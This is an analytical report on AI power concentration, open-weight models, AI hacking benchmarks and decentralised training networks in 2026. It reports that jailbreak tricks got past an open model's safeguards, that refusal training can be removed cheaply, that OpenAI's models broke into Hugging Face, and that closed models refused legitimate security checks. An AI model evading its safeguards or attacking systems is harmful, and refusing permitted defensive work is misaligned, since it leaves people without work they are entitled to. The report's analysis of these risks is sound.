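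If a government gets 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages and wages collapse, it has to find that money elsewhere, mostly by taxing AI companies. It then depends on those companies much as an oil state depends on its wells, and it loses less if its citizens go on strike or leave. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and what people read, which makes the change harder to reverse. People can still vote throughout, but they have less and less economic leverage to back up their votes.

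Open release does little to prevent this and might speed it up. If every company can get cheap, capable AI, each has more reason to replace its workers, and a company that keeps them may lose to competitors. Control of the technology could be spread widely among firms while ordinary people lost most of their power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's role in some decisions, and strengthening democratic institutions, but they don't claim to have a full solution. Most of their suggestions call for some collective authority, and many decentralists would disagree with them about that.

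Some safety researchers come much closer to the decentralist view. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety, argues that nobody, not even a well-meaning AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. It accepts that there were many Soviet spies in Senator McCarthy's time and real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed the NSA's surveillance, but argues that neither threat justified the loss of freedom. It recommends investing in safeguards while staying "empirical" about the risks, and questions whether centralised means can lead to a decentralised future. The historical argument is serious, but the United States survived the threats it mentions, so they may be a poor guide to a threat from which there might be no recovery.

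### Does one bad use condemn the power?

Many decentralists concluded from the June order that officials shouldn't have the power to block a model, because they had used it badly. The public evidence seems to support that criticism, but several of the order's sharpest critics rejected the conclusion. Anthropic, which lost the most, still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, as long as presidents had to disclose its use, courts could review it and Congress could override it.

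An invented example shows why one mistake can't settle whether reviewing new models is worthwhile. Suppose companies release 20 strong models a year and 1 in 100 is dangerous enough to block. Reviewers stop half of the dangerous models but also wrongly delay a fifth of the safe ones. Over ten years, they would stop one dangerous model and delay about 40 safe ones. If the dangerous model would have caused a catastrophe, even this system might be worth having. If it could have done nothing worse than older models already did, as Anthropic says of Fable, the benefit wouldn't justify the delays. Clearer rules could also change the result. If they led reviewers to wrongly delay only one safe model in 50, the number of needless delays would fall to about four.

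This calculation leaves out deliberate abuse, which is what decentralists fear most. A president who withheld the best AI from political opponents would do harm that can't be measured in weeks of delay, and might make himself harder to remove. The danger therefore depends largely on whether other people can correct the official who holds the power. In June they did so quite quickly, restoring Fable after 19 days. But Anthropic regained it by satisfying the same department that had banned it. A small company without lawyers, allies or a famous product might have waited much longer.

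In his reply to Sanders, Londoño argues that when a laboratory loses control of a model, it should improve its tests, not stop its work. Someone who accepts that should at least consider improving the rules when a government misuses a power. One reason to treat the two cases differently is that a customer can leave a bad company more easily than a citizen can leave a bad government. But an escaped model can attack the computers of people who never chose to deal with the company.

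The timing gives decentralists a better argument. Trump disclaimed mandatory licensing on 2 June, and ten days later his administration banned a model. If officials can get around their own written promise that easily, even a carefully drafted licensing law may not restrain them for long. Yet refusing to pass such a law wouldn't have protected Fable, because the Commerce Department relied on export powers it already had. Decentralists would also need Congress to pass a law to remove or narrow those powers.

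## Open-source coalitions and the 2026 open-weights letter

No government can switch off a model that people have already downloaded, so the June restrictions made open-weight models look more valuable to anyone who depends on AI. A month later, US officials began talking about sanctions on the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, and within ten days more than 270 had signed it. Few of the signatories are committed decentralists, but they used many of the decentralists' arguments, and some had been presenting those arguments to governments since 2023.

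### Three earlier campaigns

The coalition formed around the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a draft that exempted open-source components but not foundation models, the large general models that other companies build on. The following month GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and two other groups asked lawmakers for proportionate rules on such models. They also wanted the law to clarify that putting a component in a public repository isn't the same as selling a product. France, Germany and Italy also pressed for lighter rules that autumn, with start-ups such as France's Mistral in mind, so the open-source groups weren't solely responsible for the result.

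The campaign won an exemption in the final Act for developers who publish general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to write the technical documentation that other developers must give regulators and customers, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The campaign won almost nothing for the strongest models, because the exemption doesn't cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude models whose licences require very large users to ask permission, as Meta's licence for Llama does.

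Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, organised a broader appeal, a joint statement on AI safety and openness published on 31 October 2023, the day before governments met in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The signatories included LeCun, Ng and the journalist Maria Ressa. They granted that criminals could abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones, and they called the belief that only tight private control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The statement changed no law, but it helped to present openness as a kind of safety measure, which is how the 2026 signatories describe it.

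The coalition got its best result from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency that President Biden had asked whether to restrict open weights. Its July 2024 report assessed their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models or older tools. An open model that writes fraudulent emails adds little risk if every chatbot will write them, but one that breaks into computers adds a lot if closed models refuse to. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it, so the coalition's victory depended on what later models could do.

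### Kimi K3 and the talk of sanctions

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports the company's claim that the model rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, although Lawfare quotes a more modest statement that it "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". The model was also cheaper, and investors were alarmed.

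Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's leading model, which means training its own model on the other's outputs. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Moonshot denied the accusation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that "open source is not open season on American IP", as TechRadar reports, and threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain how good Kimi K3 was.

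The Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. Americans kept downloading the GLM models while their Chinese developer, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), was on the list. This suggests that a listing is not the effective ban on American use of a company's models that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

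Bessent also said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models yet.

### What the signatories argued

The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many systems in the US military. The signatories then make four arguments for open weights:

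- Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training one or paying top prices for every task.
- Competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".
- Customers control their own data and can't become locked into one supplier.
- Outsiders can find faults in open models, whereas a few closed models are "single points of failure".

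The 2026 open-weights letter concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that altered copies are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also calls on lawmakers to punish unlawful copying from closed models without outlawing distillation in general.

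The comparison between open weights and open-source software is only partly sound. A programmer can read open-source code, find the faulty line and publish a correction, and most users want the correction. Researchers can study open weights in ways they can't study closed models, but they can't yet read weights the way a programmer reads code. A developer who corrects a model's safeguards also can't make anyone replace the old copy, and a person who wants to misuse the model has reason to keep it.

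### Who signed

| Main interest | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Selling chips or servers | Nvidia, Dell Technologies |
| Selling cloud computing and business software | Microsoft, IBM |
| Building open-weight models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection |
| Hosting or comparing models | Arena, Hugging Face |
| Using models in products or operations | Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
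| Investing in start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
| Non-profits and advocacy groups | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla |

Some companies belong in more than one row, since Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM also publish models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) argues that everyone who opposed a ban had a business reason to. Every open model needs chips, and Nvidia can sell them no matter who made the model. This matters more to Nvidia now that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on it less. Replit sells programming tools built on other companies' models, and its president said openly that Chinese models would put welcome pressure on prices. A buyer's wish for cheaper suppliers doesn't make the argument about competition wrong, since lower prices are roughly what competition is meant to produce.

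The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with most to gain from a crackdown, had not signed the letter. Google and OpenAI added their names over the following weekend, according to Quartz (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) puts the total at more than 270 the next day. Amazon, SpaceX, Intel and AMD had joined by then. So had several companies closer to crypto, though they make up a very small share of the list. They include Coinbase, the payments company Block, the private chatbot service Venice, and Nous Research and Prime Intellect, which work on decentralized training.

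OpenAI's signature is hard to interpret. Two days before the letter, Axios had described the company as joining Anthropic in warning officials about powerful open-weight models, although an OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". On 17 August Brockman warned that open models with hacking skills close to those of the leading models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Forlini suspects that, after its experience with GPT-5.6, OpenAI mainly feared letting the government decide which models companies may offer. Altman's 2022 email suggests another possible motive, since he had seen a free model as a way to make it harder for new competitors to raise money. The letter's wording also made signing easy, because a company that opposes only "premature" restrictions can support later ones.

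### How decentralist is the letter?

The letter's passages about shared gains, customer control and single points of failure could have come from Altman's 2015 interview or from Buterin. But the signatories use these ideas to argue for American leadership and "American sovereignty", and they cite the military's use of open-source software as a point in its favour. They never mention China, although a Chinese model prompted the letter and the threat was a ban on Chinese models.

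The signatories worry about companies that lock customers in, but they don't raise the cypherpunk concern about governments spying on citizens or claim that people have a right to run a model in private. A free-market libertarian would object to the public spending. On the whole, the letter is a commercial and national case for open weights that borrows the decentralist argument about monopoly.

Widder, Whittaker and West had raised a more basic objection in a 2024 article in *Nature*, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. David Gray Widder studies the ethics of technology, Meredith Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal, and Sarah Myers West helps to lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. They accept that open AI can offer transparency and let people reuse and extend a model. But competing with the largest companies,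 they argue, also takes chips, data centres, data, and paid workers to label and correct that data, and a free download provides none of these. They add that Meta and Google can gain directly from openness, because when outside developers learn to work with software these companies started, the companies can easily absorb what those developers build. In their view, large companies also use talk of openness to resist regulation.

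The size of current models supports them. GLM-5.3, which Zhipu launched in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 753 gigabytes of memory, which would take about 24 of the best home graphics cards, with 32 gigabytes each. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would still need 12. Most users will therefore rent the hardware, often from signatories of the letter and probably with Nvidia chips.

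Open weights are still useful to a decentralist because dozens of companies can host the same model. If a customer's supplier raises its prices or obeys a government order, the customer can switch to another host. Anthropic's customers had no such choice in June. But users of open models depend on the developer for the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, notes that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

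### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July it published a reply by Amodei, who wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He admitted that banning American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, but said it wouldn't stop terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

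His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Whether it publishes the weights makes no difference to this danger, because the worst model might be one that only the Chinese army and security service ever use. His second fear is misuse and misalignment, where he thinks open weights may well be riskier. He proposed three measures:

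1. **Chip controls.** The United States and its allies should stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and crack down on smuggling. He thinks China can't overtake American models without American chips.
2. **Action against distillation.** Governments should deter copying on an industrial scale, which he says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leaders.
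3. **Equal safety tests.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

Critics quoted by The Decoder reply that cutting off China's access to chips mainly speeds up its own chip industry, and that distillation is a legitimate and useful technique. Stopping distillation also conflicts with decentralist hopes more than Amodei acknowledges. Hanson expected AI developers to stay level because knowledge leaks between them, and distillation is one of the largest leaks. If governments stop it, the leading developers keep more of their lead over everyone else, including American start-ups.

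Applying the same test to open and closed models may not affect them equally either. Suppose regulators block any model that completes a dangerous task in more than 5 percent of attempts, and two models would each complete it 60 percent of the time without safeguards. One company rents out its model behind filters that stop 95 percent of those successes, so testers record 3 percent and the model passes. The other company wants to publish its model's weights. Since users could remove the filters, testers have to remove them too, and the model fails at 60 percent. The rule would therefore let companies rent out the strongest models but not publish their weights. California's SB 1047 had already raised this conflict.

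Amodei's refusal to support a ban counts against the simplest version of the charge of regulatory capture, which Sacks had repeated that month. Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the administration who said that leading labs or their allies lobby to ban open-weight models every three to five months. The source is anonymous and names no company in the quoted remark, so we can't tell from it whether Anthropic's lobbying matches its statement.

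### What a release gives to attackers

Amodei's main objection to the letter is that its signatories assume broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer monitor its users or recall it.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Keeping the model closed hadn't prevented this, but it let the company see what was happening, ban the accounts and warn the victims.

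*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates how long defenders have before frontier hacking abilities become available to everyone. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Attackers could also afford many more attempts with open models, since a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. The simulation had no human defenders, so these results overstate what the models could do to a well-guarded company.

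Open models then improved quickly. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards taking over a program when it is told about a flaw in the program. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives these scores from Zhipu's own tests:

| Model | Launched in 2026 | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | Open | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | July | Open | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Open | 54% |
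| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | Closed | 77% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Closed | 78% |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and got the same score. Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, on any of the 41 flaws. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. But Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts.

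Zhipu waited about two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights so that security partners could test the model. Even so, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw the model complete 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, a record for an open model.

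There is less evidence of real harm. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That counts against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a closed model, because an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with the developer.

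Open models have also helped defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face found that closed models failed to help it respond, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open model. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar case, in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to check a software team's own program for security flaws. A closed model can't easily tell a defender from an attacker, since both ask it to find flaws. But closed release has helped defenders too. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's selected partners used an early version of Mythos to find more than 10,000 flaws before any open model could match it. By AISI's figures, such a head start now lasts a few months.

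Defence may be harder in biology. Amodei argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines and other defences would take years. Buterin's programme depends on the same balance between offence and defence, and Amodei wants tests to measure it before a model's release.

### Safeguards that survive tampering

The conflict would be much smaller if developers could permanently remove a model's dangerous abilities before publishing it. Instead, they usually train the finished model to refuse harmful requests, and a little further training can undo this. The House committees put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars.

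A more durable method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with conventional safeguards, and they lost no noticeable ability in other subjects. But the models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so an attacker might get around the filter by giving the model a search engine or a textbook.

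It is also unclear whether filtering would work for hacking. A developer can leave many specific facts about dangerous biology out of the training data, but skill at hacking grows out of general skill at programming, which customers want. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench after further training on programming and finding flaws, although Zhipu hadn't set out to make it so good at exploiting them. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which might let a developer publish a model without its most dangerous parts. He calls such methods promising but unproven.

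Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of the company's closed o3 model. This is a sensible test of marginal risk, and it could make equal testing workable for open models. But a release can't be reversed, and testers can only try the attacks they know about, while people will have years to invent better ones.

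### What Washington did next

By mid-November, officials had not imposed the sanctions Bessent had threatened. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report, says they were instead discussing a rule that would make companies name on their websites the Chinese models they use. The rule would cover companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model in customer service. Amodei's equal tests are not in place either. Cloud Watch (2026), a Japanese technology site, reported in August that the government's safety review left out open-weight models altogether.

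The House committees published their findings on 20 November. They warned that Chinese models were already common in American business and hard to track, and compared them to the Huawei equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. Yet the first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", which is close to what the letter's signatories had asked for. The committees want American companies to publish strong open models mainly so that customers won't depend on China.

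## Decentralized AI networks and how decentralized they are

Even if American companies publish the strong open models that the House committees want, a few firms with large data centres will still decide what those models learn and when new versions appear. Several start-ups and crypto projects want to end dependence on these firms by training and running AI on computers that many people own. They have made real technical progress, but their largest training runs are tiny compared with the leading ones, and a handful of people often control networks that supporters describe as leaderless.

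### Training over slow connections

Developers normally train a large model on thousands of chips in one building. After each training step, the chips share their corrections to the model over very fast cables. An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for this. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a group that researches trends in AI, calculates that training DeepSeek's V3 model would take about 5,000 years if the corrections were shared at 60 megabits per second.

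Researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to share much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, describe a method that works in rounds:

1. Each site starts with a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. It trains its copy alone for hundreds of steps.
3. It works out how far each of the model's parameters has moved since the round began.
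4. The sites share these changes and average them. If one site has raised a parameter by 0.10 and another has raised it by 0.04, the average change is 0.07.
5. Every site updates the shared model using the average and some of the momentum of earlier rounds, then starts again from the result.

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and each update takes two bytes per parameter, or 20 gigabytes. Sending an update over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 1,600 seconds. If each training step takes 20 seconds of computing, a site that sent an update after every step would spend 99 percent of its time waiting. If it sent one every 500 steps, the delay would average 3.2 seconds per step, and the site would spend 86 percent of its time computing.

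Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million parameters this way across eight sites. It predicted text slightly better than a model trained the ordinary way with the same computation and data, although the sites communicated 500 times less. Ordinary training with eight times as many updates produced a better model than either, but took eight times as long. The largest model in these experiments had only 400 million parameters.

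The method also becomes less efficient as more sites join. Epoch AI infers from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), by Zachary Charles and colleagues, that using eight sites instead of one harms training as much as dividing the computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to achieve the same result.

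Later methods shrink each message as well. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) divide most of the changes into blocks of 4,096 and send only the 64 largest from each. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 65,536. In the example above, the 20 gigabytes would shrink to about 270 megabytes, which the connection could send in 22 seconds. Each site also keeps track of what it left out and adds it to later messages.

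In all these schemes every site has to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. The start-up Pluralis Research gets around this by giving each computer only some of the model's layers. It has trained a model of 8 billion parameters this way, and another of 7.5 billion with a network of volunteers. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that decentralized training faces no core technical barrier. Pluralis has a commercial interest in that claim, but Epoch AI also thinks that training runs as large as today's biggest are probably feasible over the internet.

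### The models so far

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on computers spread over several continents. Nous Research followed with Consilience, and Covenant AI followed with Covenant-72B, which it described in March 2026. Lidin and colleagues compared all three with two models trained on conventional clusters. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where random guessing scores about 25 percent.

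| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Hardware | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100 chips in total | 32.7% |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved sites on the internet | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 sites at a time, open to anyone with eight B200 chips | 67.1% |
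| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Centralised cluster | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Centralised cluster | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the three decentralized models. It matched Llama 2 on this exam with about half as much training text, although it did slightly worse on some other tests. The comparison isn't controlled, because the developers used different data and training recipes. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, so Covenant AI had caught up with a model that was almost three years old.

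Sites could join and leave Covenant's run without anyone's approval. At least 70 took part over the whole run, and on average about 17 contributed to each round. But each site needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars, and probably an unusually fast internet connection. Lidin and colleagues report that sites spent about 70 seconds communicating after every 20 minutes of computing, at download speeds of up to 500 megabits per second. Their compression figures imply that each site's message was about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of those at that speed would take ten minutes, much longer than the reported 70 seconds.

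Prime Intellect also used a decentralized network for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its best attempts. This suits scattered computers because they can make the attempts separately and send back only the results. To train INTELLECT-2 in 2025, Prime Intellect started with an existing model with 32 billion parameters and used more than 800 computers to generate attempts. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) cite tests suggesting that the finished model may have been slightly worse than the original, but they aren't sure the decentralized method was the cause.

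Prime Intellect went back to a centralised setup for its next and larger project, INTELLECT-3. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in July 2026, and Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, now calls it a "neocloud", a company that rents out computing for AI. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, October 2026) describes how more than 2,000 of the company's AI agents rewrote one of its programs. The agents ran on GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model, which Prime Intellect serves to customers. The company still supports open AI, but its business no longer depends on decentralised training.

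### The distance from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than those for the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest models. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade because decentralized projects would struggle to gather enough chips.

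Epoch AI used two earlier networks to judge how many chips a decentralized AI project might attract. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, was powerful enough at its peak to train a model of roughly GPT-4's size in 100 days. Bitcoin's miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy an AI data centre big enough for a frontier model. From these comparisons, Epoch AI thinks decentralized networks could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times their 2025 size. The range is so wide because nobody knows whether AI training will attract volunteers, as Folding@home did, or investors, as Bitcoin did.

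Covenant-72B did little to close the gap. Its training took an estimated 5 × 10^23 operations, based on the common rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter for each token. That is eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 used, but still within the range Epoch AI had already counted.

An open project can use much more computation if it has a rich donor. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model that should take about five times as much computation to train as Covenant-72B, by the same rule. Anyone can follow the training live and inspect the code. But the computing time was a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, so the project spreads knowledge but not ownership of the hardware.

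The low-communication training that lets 20 small owners cooperate also lets one large company expand beyond its local power grid. Kryś and colleagues recommend calling it "distributed" training when one organisation coordinates several data centres, and "decentralised" when a community supplies the computers and no one is in charge. Google and OpenAI have already trained models across more than one data centre. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says the approach is attractive because five gigawatts of electricity are hard to find in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a possible ten-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead.

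### How Bittensor pays its contributors

Covenant AI found its contributors through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work in a cryptocurrency called TAO. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, counts 128 "subnets" on it, each for a task such as generating images or training a language model. Each subnet's owner designs the task and the scoring rules. Participants called miners do the work, and validators score it.

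The network creates half a TAO every 12 seconds, or 3,600 a day, worth about $1.2 million at the price in March 2026. Each subnet's miners divide 41 percent of its share, its validators divide another 41 percent, and its owner keeps the remaining 18 percent.

Since November 2025, a Bittensor subnet's share of newly created TAO has depended on how much TAO investors move into it, so a subnet can earn more by exciting investors than by producing better AI. Creating coins lets Bittensor pay for work before anyone is willing to buy the results, and a subnet can pay well for years without any customers. However, creating coins also dilutes the value of existing ones.

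To decide which contributions deserved payment, Covenant's validator tested a sample of the proposed changes on a little text to see whether they improved the model's predictions. To catch sites that copied others' work, it checked whether a site's changes helped more with the data assigned to that site than with other data. It also limited the influence of unusually large changes. These checks should discourage laziness and crude sabotage, but they would be less likely to catch someone who improved the model's predictions while also training a hidden harmful behavior into it.

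### Who controls the network

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) used 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025 to measure how evenly Bittensor distributed rewards and stake. Stake is the TAO that people commit to a subnet, and it gives validators' scores more weight. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake and received 24 percent of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets held a majority of the stake.

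Miners' rewards also followed wealth more closely than quality. The correlation between a miner's stake and rewards was usually between 0.5 and 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between quality score and rewards.

These figures may understate concentration, because one person can own many wallets, or overstate it, because a validator's wallet can represent many people who have delegated their stake to it. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company. They also found that subnets became less concentrated as they grew older and larger. Most importantly, their data end the day before Bittensor began using a market instead of a committee to divide rewards among subnets, so they don't measure the network's current concentration.

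A dispute in April 2026 raised the same concern about the people who run Bittensor. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that his company was leaving the network, a month after it had published the network's best-known achievement. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), three people held the keys needed to approve upgrades, which Bittensor presented as shared governance. Dare said that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled the group in practice. He accused Steeves of cutting off payments to Covenant's subnets and timing large token sales to pressure the company.

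Steeves's first public response did not address these accusations. He said the episode would lead to a new system in which owners commit their tokens for long periods, so that investors can see in advance if an owner plans to leave. TAO lost about a quarter of its value that evening before partly recovering, and The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* put the loss at close to $900 million. Dare's account is one side of a business quarrel, but three people are very few for a network worth billions of dollars, whether or not he is right.

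How decentralized Covenant-72B is therefore depends on whether the question is about ownership, use or rules. Dozens of people owned the hardware, and anyone may use or alter the finished model under a permissive licence. But Covenant AI chose the data and the training method, its validator determined whose work counted, and three people could change the underlying network. Every message between sites also passed through storage run by one American company, Cloudflare. Even *Counterweights and Complementarities* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which argues that blockchains can counter AI's tendency to centralise, concedes that using a blockchain doesn't guarantee decentralization.

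### Venice and private AI

A person can also gain some independence from the large AI companies without training a model. Erik Voorhees, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift, launched the chatbot service Venice in 2024. It mainly offers open-weight models and keeps users' past conversations in their own browsers. Venice says it doesn't store prompts, and that it passes them to the computers running the models without revealing who sent them.

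Voorhees argues that people tell chatbots things they would once have kept to themselves. A company that saves those conversations under users' names can lose them to hackers, exploit them commercially or hand them to a government. He calls for a "separation of mind and state", much as Bitcoin's supporters want to separate money from the state. He also objects to companies deciding which questions an AI may answer. His privacy argument is close to the cypherpunks' original concern. It applies even to a friendly company, because a court can order the company to hand over what it has stored.

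Venice's basic design doesn't fully meet the cypherpunk standard of privacy through mathematics. The computer that runs the model has to read the prompt, and a prompt about someone's job, illness and home town may identify them without a name. Users also have to trust Venice's claim that it keeps no records. Allen and colleagues describe a partial remedy, a secure area inside a chip that hides the data from the computer's owner. It can also prove which program it ran, but users then have to trust the chip's maker instead. Running a model at home is even more private, but the largest open models need far more hardware than most people own.

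This kind of privacy also weakens safety, because it rules out the monitoring that let Anthropic catch hackers using Claude. A service that keeps no records can refuse a dangerous request, but it can't easily detect that one person has divided an attack into 50 harmless-looking questions.

### A map of the alternatives

In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published a broader survey of the field, *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen. It draws on interviews with 36 people who build or study such systems, and covers nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. It found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else. It also concluded that AI need not end up concentrated, and that the alternatives can be useful without matching the frontier.

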